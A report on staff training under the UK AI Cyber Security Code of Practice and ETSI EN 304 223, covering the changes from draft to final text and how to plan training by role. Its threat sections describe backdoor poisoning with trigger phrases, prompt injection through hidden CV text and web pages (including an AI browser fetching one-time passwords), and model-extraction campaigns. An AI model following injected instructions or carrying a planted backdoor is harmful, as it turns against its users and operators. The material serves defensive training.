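# Staff awareness of AI security threats under the UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice

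## What the UK code and the ETSI standard require

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The Code has thirteen principles for protecting AI systems against attack, from design to disposal. Under Principle 1, "Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks", organisations that build or run AI systems undertake to teach their staff how attackers target such systems and what defences exist. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted the text almost unchanged, as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard in December 2025.

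### Terms and parties

AI security is the part of cyber security that protects AI models and systems from attack. It does not cover attacks that criminals carry out using AI, such as phishing emails written by a chatbot. DSIT made this distinction in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the May 2024 consultation paper that contained the first version of the Code ("the draft"). DSIT limited the paper to cyber risks to AI and left risks that stem from AI to other parts of government.

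Data poisoning means putting malicious data into a training set to damage or change a model's behaviour. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the input arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads. Model theft means copying a model, either by stealing its files or by querying it and training an imitation (model extraction). Only data poisoning has an entry in the Code's glossary, but the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* also defines prompt injection and model extraction. DSIT commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the company Kainos, and published it with the Code. Principle 1 names no attacks, so each organisation has to choose which threats to teach.

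DSIT divides the AI supply chain into roles, and one organisation can hold several. A Developer is an organisation or person that creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator deploys a model or system within its infrastructure. A Data Custodian controls the permissions, integrity and policies for the data that an AI system uses. An End-user is an employee or consumer who uses the system. Principle 1 applies primarily to System Operators, Developers and Data Custodians. End-users have no duties under it, but those who use AI as employees are among the people to be trained.

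According to DSIT, even an employer that buys in all its AI is likely to be a System Operator under the Code. Firms that only resell AI models or components are probably outside the Code, as are academics whose systems will never be deployed. It is less clear whether the Code covers a business whose staff only use a public chatbot in a browser, since the business has arguably deployed nothing in its own infrastructure.

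In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The draft also used "could" for things that are possible. The Code is voluntary, but DSIT expects anyone who claims to follow it to meet every "shall" requirement.

### From the draft to the final wording

Before the Code, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, had already included awareness of threats in its machine learning principles, as principle 1.1. It covered the topic again in its guidelines for secure AI system development, published in November 2023 with its American counterpart and other partners and endorsed by agencies from 18 countries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published these guidelines. They are mainly for providers of AI systems, but they urge managers and risk owners to read them, as well as data scientists and developers.

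DSIT built the draft on the NCSC's guidelines. Principle 1 had eight provisions in the draft and has five in the final Code. The table pairs the draft and final provisions by content, which is not always how DSIT paired them, and adds the numbers ETSI later gave the final provisions.

| Draft (May 2024) | Force | Final Code (January 2025) | Force | ETSI number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Run a continuous awareness programme on threats to AI systems | shall | 1.1 Include AI security in the cyber security training programme; review and update it regularly, for instance when a major new threat appears | shall | 5.1.1-1 |
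| 1.1.1 Review the content at least every six months | shall | Absorbed into 1.1, without the interval | shall | – |
| 1.1.2 Build AI training into existing security training | could | Absorbed into 1.1 | shall | – |
| No counterpart | – | 1.1.1 Tailor the training to staff members' roles and responsibilities | shall | 5.1.1-1.1 |
| 1.2 Developer organisations give their staff regular updates on threats to AI systems | should | 1.2 All organisations require all staff to keep up with AI-related threats and, where available, mitigations | shall | 5.1.1-2 |
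| 1.2.1 Send the updates through several channels | should | 1.2.1 Send the updates through several channels | should | 5.1.1-2.1 |
| 1.3 Train developers in secure coding for AI | shall | 1.2.2 Train developers in secure coding and system design for AI | shall | 5.1.1-2.2 |
| 1.3.1 Teach developers to use AI to make code more secure | should | No counterpart | – | – |
| 1.4 Teach developers why AI systems are complex and therefore prone to security faults | shall | No counterpart | – | – |

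A public consultation ran between the two versions, from 15 May to 9 August 2024. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 107 respondents who answered the question on Principle 1, 90% supported its inclusion, 5% opposed it and 6% did not know (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). None of the draft's other eleven principles drew more support. However, respondents were answering about the draft wording, so the 90% does not show approval of the final text, which is stricter in places.

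Sixty-four people commented on the principle, 58 of whom supported it. They most often proposed new provisions, and many wanted changes to provision 1.1. DSIT summarised the comments by theme without listing individual proposals, so it is hard to link edits to specific comments. But it gave reasons for most of its edits, and readers can compare those reasons with the two texts.

The draft Code called for a continuous awareness programme about AI and said organisations could build it into their existing security training. The final Code requires organisations to include AI security in their cyber security training programme. DSIT wanted to make clear that it was not proposing a separate training regime for AI. This should make provision 1.1 cheaper to meet for an organisation that already runs security training. One that doesn't would presumably have to start a programme before it could claim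 to meet the provision.

DSIT removed the draft's six-month limit for reviewing AI security training material, along with all other fixed periods in the principle, to avoid being too prescriptive. The Code now requires review "regularly" and gives the arrival of substantial new threats as an example of when to act, but it does not define "regularly". For the purposes of the guide, Sotiropoulos takes it to mean a frequency that depends on risk and operational needs, from continuous, daily or weekly action in high-risk cases to quarterly or annual action where the risk is lower. On that reading, a low-risk organisation may review its material half as often as the draft required, while a high-risk one has to do so much more often. An assessor can therefore no longer check compliance just by comparing two dates, and has to judge whether the interval suits the risk.

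DSIT presents the requirement to tailor training to staff roles as an amendment of draft provision 1.1.2, but it is in substance new, because that provision was about using existing security training and did not mention roles. The draft had singled out developers for special training and treated all other staff alike. Under the final provision 1.1.1, giving the same course to a data engineer, a lawyer and a call-centre worker would not be enough.

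Provision 1.2 changed the most, though DSIT says only that it is now "clearer" about what organisations expect of their staff. Under the draft, developer organisations *should* send their staff regular updates. Under the final Code, every organisation covered by the principle *shall* require all staff to maintain awareness of the latest threats and of proposed mitigations where these exist. Draft 1.2 did not apply to a bank that bought its fraud-detection model from a supplier, unless the bank was also a developer organisation. If the bank claims to follow the final Code, it must now require this awareness of all employees, including those who never use the model.

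The duty itself has also changed. An organisation could comply with the draft recommendation by sending a newsletter, but now it has to require its staff to keep themselves informed, which is harder to demonstrate. Provision 1.2.1 still begins with "These updates", although the redrafting removed the updates from 1.2. The sensible reading is that organisations still need to supply the information, preferably through several channels such as bulletins, newsletters and internal platforms, since staff can hardly be expected to find it all themselves.

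A session on deepfakes may well be worth holding, but it would not by itself satisfy Principle 1. The wording of 1.2 could mislead a trainer on this point, because it also changed from threats that could affect AI systems in the draft to "AI-related" threats in the final version. Taken alone, the new phrase could include deepfake calls and machine-written phishing. However, the principle's title refers to AI *security* threats, and Sotiropoulos places the misuse of AI outside the scope of the guide, while noting some overlap.

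Final provision 1.2.2, on developer training, repeats draft 1.3 nearly word for word, including its focus on preventing and mitigating vulnerabilities in "AI algorithms, models, and associated software". DSIT's government response wrongly describes it as draft 1.3.1 with amendments for clarity. The final text adds system design to secure coding and makes clear that the organisation provides the training. That second change is helpful because the draft's "Developers shall receive training" could refer either to organisations in the Developer role or to individual programmers, whereas the final text uses a lowercase "d" and means staff.

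Draft 1.3.1 covered how developers might use AI, particularly large language models, to make their code more secure. Principle 1 no longer includes it, and DSIT gave no reason for dropping it. It may have seemed out of place in a document about protecting AI, since it concerned AI as a security tool. Teaching programmers to use AI coding assistants is now neither recommended nor required, although anyone who relies on the government response alone could conclude that it has gone from a recommendation to a requirement.

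**Why AI systems are fragile.** Draft 1.4 required awareness training for developers in what makes machine learning systems especially complex, such as tangled data dependencies, layered software and intricate configurations. DSIT deleted it so that the Code would stay relevant as technology changes, and stated that the content had moved to the implementation guide. Even if all of it had moved, it would no longer be mandatory, because Sotiropoulos presents the guide's contents as examples of how to meet the Code and accepts that organisations may use other solutions. A training manager can therefore omit this topic and still meet every "shall" in Principle 1, although it is difficult to see how developers could learn to secure AI systems without it.

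The number of mandatory provisions has stayed at four, but their emphasis has shifted from developers towards the whole workforce. That may strain smaller organisations, and respondents to the consultation warned DSIT that the market might not supply enough skills to implement the Code.

The Code also has provisions relevant to staff outside Principle 1. Organisations should encourage employees to report potential security risks in AI systems (2.5.1), and Developers and System Operators should make End-users aware of prohibited uses (4.5). Where a Developer cannot resolve a threat, the System Operator shall tell End-users about it (3.2). System Operators shall also inform End-users of security-relevant updates (10.2.2). When the End-users are employees, it makes sense to plan these messages together with the training.

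### The ETSI documents

DSIT always meant the Code to become an international standard. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a technical specification (TS 104 223), appeared in April 2025, less than three months after the Code. According to ETSI, the committee responsible for it, Securing Artificial Intelligence, includes representatives of governments and international organisations as well as cyber security experts. In May ETSI (2025) published its version of the implementation guide as a technical report, TR 104 128. That report cannot use "shall", so nothing in it can be a requirement.

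In December 2025 ETSI's specification became a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same title, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The wording of Principle 1 is the same in the Code and both ETSI documents, apart from spelling ("organizations") and numbering. In the ETSI documents, clause 5.1.1 contains all of Principle 1, and the Code's provision 1.1.1, on tailoring, is numbered 5.1.1-1.1. These numbers are easy to confuse, so a policy or contract that cites a provision should also name the document.

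ETSI did change some of the text around the principle. It counts an organisation as a System Operator if it is responsible for deploying an AI system "and/or its ongoing maintenance", so a contractor that only maintains a system may now fall under Principle 1. ETSI also says that Developers can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act and System Operators can be "deployers".

Principle 1 refers to nine outside publications, including the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and the catalogue of AI attack mitigations from MITRE, an American research organisation. TS 104 223 listed these as normative references, which ETSI describes as necessary for applying the document, so a strict assessor could have asked whether an organisation had used them. The later European Standard, EN 304 223, lists them as informative references, which may help but are not required for conformance.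 It also refers to TS 104 216, a separate specification for conformance assessment.

A technical specification needs only the approval of the ETSI committee that wrote it. A European Standard also has to go through the national standards organisations, and for EN 304 223 that procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. The AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative, held a session to help people comment on the draft. Once a European Standard is adopted, the national bodies must publish or endorse it and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, which leaves one text across many countries. For EN 304 223, they had until 30 September 2026. Estonia's version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's followed as SIST's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

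Companies do not have to follow EN 304 223 unless a law or contract requires it. The duties that come with a European Standard fall on standards bodies. EU law can link a standard to a particular act, so that companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the act. EVS lists no directive or regulation in connection with EN 304 223. In the UK, some respondents to the consultation wanted DSIT to make the requirements mandatory. DSIT said in 2024 that it would keep the need for regulation under review, and later decided to concentrate on the global standard.

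An obligation to train staff is more likely to come from a contract. Under provision 2.7 of the Code, Developers and System Operators that use an external provider should ensure that the provider also follows the Code, and ETSI kept an equivalent provision in its standard. A customer's contract may therefore require a supplier to train its staff on AI security, even if the supplier never volunteered to follow either document.

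DSIT (2025) promised in its January 2025 press release to update the Code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions once these existed. A year later the trade association techUK, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), expected the update "soon". On 19 May 2026 the government web page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still showed no change since 31 January 2025. The delay matters little for staff training, because the five provisions are the same in substance. It matters more to an organisation that only maintains AI systems, because the update would bring ETSI's broader definition of a System Operator into the UK Code.

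## Choosing what to teach each group of staff

Principle 1 does not include a syllabus, so the organisation has to write one. It first has to decide whether the course should cover attacks carried out *with* AI. It then has to list the AI systems in use, find out who can affect each one, match the threats to those people, and state what each of them should do differently after the training.

### Whether to include deepfakes and AI-written phishing

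An organisation can satisfy Principle 1 without mentioning deepfake calls or chatbot-written phishing emails, even though provision 1.2 uses the phrase "AI-related". It may still want to teach staff about them.

The case for teaching staff about AI-enabled attacks such as phishing is that nearly all employees open emails, whereas most will never touch a training dataset. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts have seen both state-backed and financially motivated attackers use generative AI to make phishing more convincing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, lists scams and fraud among seven kinds of misuse. ETSI's implementation guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), offers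 some support too, suggesting that companies providing large language models (LLMs) share case studies of generative AI misuse with their staff.

The main argument against covering deepfakes is that they take time from other material. Twenty minutes on deepfakes in a half-hour session leaves ten for everything that Principle 1 is about. An organisation with a security training programme probably teaches phishing already, and staff should respond to a suspicious payment request in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, by calling the supposed sender on a known number. A manager who counts the deepfake session towards Principle 1 could also report full attendance without having taught anyone how attackers target AI systems.

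On balance, it seems best to cover deepfakes and AI-written phishing in the existing phishing module, and to reserve the AI security module, with its own attendance record, for threats to AI systems.

### Listing the systems and the people who can affect them

IT leaders cannot secure models they do not know exist, according to an AI News article on the ETSI standard. They also cannot train people to protect those models. The list of AI systems should include AI features inside purchased software and any tools that staff have adopted without asking the IT department, so it is worth consulting department heads as well as IT. An organisation that follows the Code will need much of this information anyway for Principle 5, "Identify, track, and protect assets".

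Five facts about each system are enough to plan the training:

- who supplies the model
- what data the organisation uses to train or adapt it
- what outside text it reads, such as emails, CVs or web pages
- what it can do besides answering, such as issuing refunds or searching a customer database
- who can send it queries, and how many

If the organisation trains a model on its own data, its staff need to know about data poisoning. A system that reads outside text is at risk of indirect prompt injection, and the risk is greater if the system can also take actions. Model extraction becomes a concern when strangers can query a valuable model in bulk.

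The people who can affect an AI system often don't have AI in their job titles. A fraud analyst who marks past payments as genuine or fraudulent produces training data, as does an outside contractor who labels documents. A marketing employee who edits a chatbot's standing instructions can change how it treats every customer, and a procurement buyer may decide whose model the organisation relies on.

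### Data poisoning

A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning in which the poisoned examples train the model to misbehave only when a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the input. The model otherwise works normally, so routine tests can miss the fault.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, a trigger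 and gibberish.

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, or about one token (a word or part of a word) in 620,000.

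Few organisations train a language model from scratch, but many fine-tune one by training an existing model further on their own data. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, teaching it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

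A trainer should mention the study's limits. Producing gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not measure how hard that would be for an outsider. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

Even so, the findings suggest that a big dataset doesn't dilute a small amount of poison, and that someone reading a sample might not spot it. Prevention depends on the people who choose, collect and label data, which means Data Custodians and developers. They should learn to accept only data whose origin they can trace, and to restrict and record changes to it. Whoever hires labelling contractors should also attend the training, because fine-tuning data often comes from contractors and, as Souly and colleagues note, an attacker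 could infiltrate them.

The figure of 250 documents applies to language models, and we can infer little from it about a fraud model, which learns from transactions. But a criminal could attack a fraud model in a similar way, by getting fraudulent payments labelled as genuine so that the model learns to let similar ones through. Investigators who deal with missed fraud are the staff most likely to notice, so they need to know that a sudden run of similar misses may be an attack.

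### Prompt injection

LLM applications usually combine the developer's instructions and outside content in a single prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article by David C from December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. If the model follows this instruction, the candidate controls the system's decision without having access to the system.

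Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, though many web developers will think they are the same problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep whatever the user types separate from the commands. Language models have no equivalent defence, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. Where the remaining risk is too high, an LLM may be unsuitable.

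This casts doubt on part of ETSI's implementation guide, which for chatbots recommends training engineers in secure coding, "including implementing input validation to mitigate prompt injections". Input validation means checking that input has an acceptable form. It works well for a date field, because a programmer can define what a date looks like, but a chatbot has to accept ordinary language, and attacks are also written in ordinary language. David C warns in particular against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

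The advice isn't wrong, as long as "mitigate" means "make somewhat harder". Developers can limit the length of inputs, strip out hidden text and mark outside content as data. David C reports that Microsoft found such marking helpful. But a developer who leaves the course believing that input validation stops prompt injection may build something dangerous. Under Principle 2, ETSI's guide does describe input validation as a way to "prevent" prompt injection, and training slides should not repeat that wording.

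More of the developers' training time should go on limiting what the system can do once an attacker has fooled it. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code, outside the model. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A chatbot reading a customer's message could then look up only that customer's orders. A good classroom exercise is to take a real system, list every tool it can use, and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to each.

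Developers can do most to prevent prompt injection, but other staff can help. Operations staff may catch an attack early, because attackers usually need several attempts and leave failed tool calls in the logs. Security teams and risk owners need to know that no product will remove the risk, so that they do not buy one and assume the problem is solved. Recruiters can report cases where an AI screening tool gives a weak candidate a strangely high score.

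There are fewer statistics to give staff. David C writes that attacks are regularly reported and notes that OWASP, a software security project, ranks prompt injection first among threats to LLM applications, but gives no count of incidents. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe a named case in a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies. The US agencies say MiniMax, a Chinese company, used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. They do not say whether the attempt worked.

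### Model theft

The defences against theft of a model's files are familiar ones, such as access controls and careful handling of passwords and keys. Model extraction, which is less familiar, relies on distillation, or training one model on another's answers. AI companies use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax conducted over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports about 29 million more exchanges, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's Qwen lab and dated to between April and June. The headline of Tom's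 Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* later put Alibaba's training queries at 151 million. The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so a total or growth rate calculated from them would be unreliable.

Most of these numbers come from the company under attack, which also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. The American agencies support the general picture and name six Chinese companies, but give only rough quantities. Attribution can be weaker in other cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, manipulated its models to obtain their protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI linked part of that activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*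 (2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence. Trainers can leave aside who was responsible and concentrate on how to recognise the attack.

A single extraction query may look harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from huge numbers of similar prompts on a few narrow subjects, sent at coordinated times from accounts that sometimes shared payment methods. The American agencies add two signs, which are new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and usage out of proportion to the subscription. Operations staff can see these signs in combined logs, but a customer service employee reading one conversation cannot. Staff should also learn to look for linked accounts before blocking one, because Anthropic found a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that the company banned.

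Most other employees can skip training on model extraction. Google, which caught an extraction campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, says extraction does not typically put average users at risk. A business that rents its language model from a supplier cannot lose that model to extraction, but it may own others that criminals would like to copy, such as a fraud model they could use to test payments in private.

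### What the implementation guide recommends

ETSI's guide proposes a general awareness course on AI concepts, threats, regulations, and how to monitor for threats and report concerns (clause 6.1.1), plus training for specific roles (clause 6.1.2). Engineers study secure coding and AI-specific vulnerabilities. Chief information security officers study governance, incident response and regulatory compliance. Risk officers learn risk frameworks, mitigation and threat modelling (systematically working out how someone might attack a system). IT operations staff learn to implement and maintain security controls on live systems.

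ETSI gives this division for a chatbot and recommends a "similar approach" in its other three scenarios. The table shows that the subject matter varies more than the roles do. Its last column comes from clause 6.1.5, on secure coding.

| Scenario | General and threat training | Training for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built on a supplier's LLM | Personal and confidential data, false answers, overreliance, ethical use; OWASP's top ten risks for LLM applications | Secure coding, including input validation |
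| Fraud detection model, trained further by the company using it | Poisoning, evasion (inputs designed to cause wrong results), extraction, attacks that reveal training data, supply-chain attacks | Adversarial attacks, using OWASP's AI Exchange |
| LLM provider selling access to its own model | Poisoning, prompt injection, safety, data protection; red teaming (staged attacks to find weaknesses) | As for fraud detection, plus system design against jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) |
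| Open-access LLM from a small organisation | Self-training on national guidelines, OWASP material and reports on general-purpose AI | Coding against LLM threats, handling sensitive training data |

The guide relies heavily on OWASP, probably in part because its author, Sotiropoulos, co-leads OWASP's top ten for LLM applications, a role DSIT discloses. This is mostly an advantage, because the material is free and specific. The chatbot row needs some care, though. It names false answers and overreliance, which are worth teaching but are not attacks, and it mentions prompt injection, the main threat, only indirectly, through the OWASP list. A trainer who taught only the named topics would leave prompt injection out.

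Small organisations can replace a formal secure-coding course with written coding standards, code reviews and mentoring. Larger ones that buy a course should check its contents first because, as David C points out, not every course on building AI systems covers prompt injection.

Clause 6.1 has no separate training for ordinary End-users or Data Custodians. The gap is strange for Data Custodians, since Principle 1 applies to them directly and they are well placed to stop poisoning. Under Principle 2, ETSI suggests workshops where Data Custodians discuss data needs and access with developers and security staff, and a training manager could add a session on poisoning. End-users have only the general course. The most useful part for them is how to report a concern, and it needs examples from their own work.

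### Illustrative example: a firm of 400

Suppose a firm of 400 people runs a customer chatbot built on a supplier's LLM and a fraud model trained on the firm's own transaction records. The chatbot can look up orders and issue refunds. The firm already covers deepfakes and phishing in its security course, so the hours below are only for threats to AI systems. Neither the Code nor the guide sets hours, so these are based on a judgement of which staff can do or prevent the most damage.

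| Group | Hours | Topics | What they should do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 staff | 0.5 each, 200 in total | What the two systems do; how hidden instructions and bad data can mislead them; how to report a concern | Report strange chatbot answers or fraud scores the same day; ask before using an AI tool that is not on the firm's list |
| 12 developers | 8 each, 96 in total | Prompt injection and permissions; poisoning; extraction and evasion; secure coding; threat modelling | Write down the worst possible misuse of each tool before connecting it to the chatbot; enforce refund limits in ordinary code; train only on approved data |
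| 6 operations staff | 4 each, 24 in total | Signs of extraction; failed tool calls; protecting model files and keys | Review combined logs for these signs; look for linked accounts before blocking one; remove access that nobody needs |
| 3 data custodians | 3 each, 9 in total | Poisoning; tracing data sources; labelling and contractors | Reject data of unknown origin; limit who can change labels; investigate unusual label changes before retraining |
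| 2 security and risk staff | 6 each, 12 in total | Remaining risk from prompt injection; threat modelling; governance; incident response | Record whether the firm accepts the remaining risk before each chatbot release; prepare a plan for withdrawing either system |

The total is 341 hours. The 23 specialists attend the general session as well as their own, so a developer spends eight and a half hours in training.

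Giving the other 377 people the same half hour of training would not fit well with the requirement to tailor training to roles. The firm can fix this without adding time by giving everyone the same first twenty minutes and using the last ten for an example from their own department. Call-centre staff might look at a chatbot conversation in which a customer tries to talk the chatbot into giving a refund, and fraud investigators might look at a batch of wrongly labelled payments.

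The last column needs entries that can be checked, such as a written note on each new chatbot tool. "Understand prompt injection" would be a poor entry, because nobody could tell from a developer's work whether it had happened.

The general session takes up 59% of the hours, so its length has the biggest effect on total training time. Extending it by fifteen minutes would add 100 hours, slightly more than all the firm's developer training takes. The developers would probably make better use of another 100 hours, particularly while the chatbot can issue refunds.

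## Delivering the training, keeping it current and testing it

### How often to review the material

The Code asks only for "regular" reviews of the training material and does not specify how often staff must take the course. For chatbots, ETSI's guide suggests that large organisations review the material at least once a year and offer a way to register for updates. Smaller organisations can log significant developments, such as a new version of OWASP's top ten for LLM applications, and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions.

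A yearly review may be enough for a low-risk chatbot that gives out opening hours, but it seems too infrequent for one that can issue refunds.

A yearly review can fall behind new threats, such as those that came with AI browsers in 2025. These browsers can open pages, click and type on a user's behalf, using accounts the user is already logged in to. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack that the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The team hid instructions in a web page, for instance as white text on a white background. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the instructions, which could make it fetch a one-time password from the user's email or open a banking site.

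Until then, a trainer could reasonably have told staff that the main risk of an AI summary was that it might be wrong. Afterwards, staff needed to know not to use an AI browser on unfamiliar pages while logged in to email or a bank. A firm that revised its slides every January would have kept giving the old advice for the rest of the year. The six-month limit that DSIT dropped from the draft would have shortened this delay but not eliminated it.

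An update triggered by the event could have reached staff within days. Waiting for a new version of the OWASP list would not have worked, because prompt injection was already on it and only the harm that a hijacked tool could do had changed. Academic papers can be slow too. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review of attacks on AI programming tools, warns that its findings may be out of date by the time it is published.

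Event triggers have a weakness of their own. If nobody notices the event, nothing happens, and there is no missed deadline to give the problem away. They also miss gradual changes, such as staff turnover or the spread of AI features in purchased software. It therefore makes sense to keep a fixed date as a backstop. For the example firm of 400, a full review every six months seems reasonable, with an immediate update when:

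- someone demonstrates an attack on a type of product that the firm uses
- the firm gives an AI system a new tool, permission or source of outside text
- a member of staff reports an attack or a near miss
- a supplier removes or weakens a safeguard.

Most AI security news will not change what staff at the firm should do. The firm can log it and leave it for the next review, since staff who receive weekly warnings will probably stop reading them.

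### Channels, and methods for small teams

ETSI recommends making one team member responsible for tracking changes. That person can do much of the job with free sources, including newsletters from the NCSC, OWASP and the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator), and public Slack channels run by MITRE and OWASP. For fraud detection, ETSI also suggests automated news feeds. It wants everyone to contribute updates through team messaging channels too. This is useful as long as the named person still decides what goes out. The role needs a deputy, or updates will stop whenever the named person is on holiday.

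Under provision 1.2.1, organisations should use several channels. An urgent warning could go by email and chat to the people who use the affected tool, while less urgent updates go in a newsletter. The warning should start with what to do, as few employees will need to know how the attack works. After the Comet demonstration, a firm could have written: "Do not ask an AI browser to summarise a page while you are logged in to company email. If you have already done so, tell the security team today."

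Suppose a team of five relies on code review and mentoring instead of a formal course, and its coding standard requires ordinary code to check every refund against a limit. The reviewer of each change looks for that check and, if it is missing, explains to the author what an attacker could do. The author learns from a real mistake, and the review comment serves as a record. This works only if the reviewer understands the subject, so at least one developer needs proper training first.

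Practical exercises can also be cheap. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a university course in which students attack a review site with prompt injection and make an agent with too many permissions run database commands. They also poison a document that an LLM application later retrieves, which leads an agent to run unauthorised commands. The security company PortSwigger hosts some of these exercises, so a small team could use them.

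### The reporting route

Training staff to spot strange behaviour achieves little if they don't know whom to tell. Provision 2.5.1 is about reporting risks. To implement it for a chatbot, ETSI suggests a dedicated messaging channel and a template that covers problems such as leaked data and inappropriate responses. For a fraud model, it suggests anonymous reporting, with follow-up on how the organisation dealt with each risk. A small team can log reports as tickets on its existing task board.

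The template should ask for a copy of the conversation or document, because a language model may answer differently next time and the security team may not be able to reproduce the fault. Anonymous reporting is best as a second option, because it is harder to ask an anonymous reporter for missing details.

People often fail to report even obvious threats. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024) cites an earlier study at MITRE in which only 35% of employees reported an unambiguous approach from a foreign adversary on LinkedIn to the organisation. A strange chatbot answer is much easier to dismiss. ETSI recommends recognising people who report problems, and a short reply telling them what happened next would probably help too.

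### Whether awareness training changes behaviour

No published controlled trial appears to have tested staff training on prompt injection or any other attack on AI systems, so anyone who buys such a course is relying on evidence from other areas.

The closest evidence on training courses comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which compared warnings instead. In the study, 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with AI agents that the researchers had compromised, for instance by hiding an instruction in a CV. Only 8.6% of those who saw a single disclaimer at the start noticed anything odd or were unsure, compared with 25% of those who received an alert that interrupted their work. People with IT expertise did slightly worse than everyone else, so a firm should not assume that its developers would notice.

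Over 90% of participants who noticed an attack after receiving one of the two stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future. Li and colleagues take this as support for training with simulated attacks, but they did not check whether anyone was more careful afterwards. The percentages are also rough, because the paper gives the three group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

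Researchers have tested phishing training far more thoroughly. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Those in the four training groups saw training material if they clicked the link, while the control group saw only an error page. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email the person had just fallen for.

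On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from about 1.8% for the least successful email to 30.8% for the most successful, which was about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

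Staff also took a separate security course every year, and those who had taken it recently were no better at avoiding the emails than those who had taken it many months before. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because the annual course was mandatory and so there was no untrained group. Still, it gives a training manager little reason to expect much from a yearly refresher.

One likely reason for the small effect is that few staff read the material. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of sessions. People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who received one but didn't finish it. But they had chosen to finish, so they may already have been more careful. With static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing, perhaps partly because only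 people who kept failing were given several sessions to complete.

An earlier field study from ETH Zurich had even worse results. As Ho and colleagues describe it, Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022) sent eight simulated phishing emails to about 14,000 employees of a large organisation over 15 months. Employees who received training after clicking, in the form of a static page with an optional exercise, went on to fail more often than those who received none. In a smaller study in 2024, Lain's team found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again, so staff may benefit mainly from the reminder.

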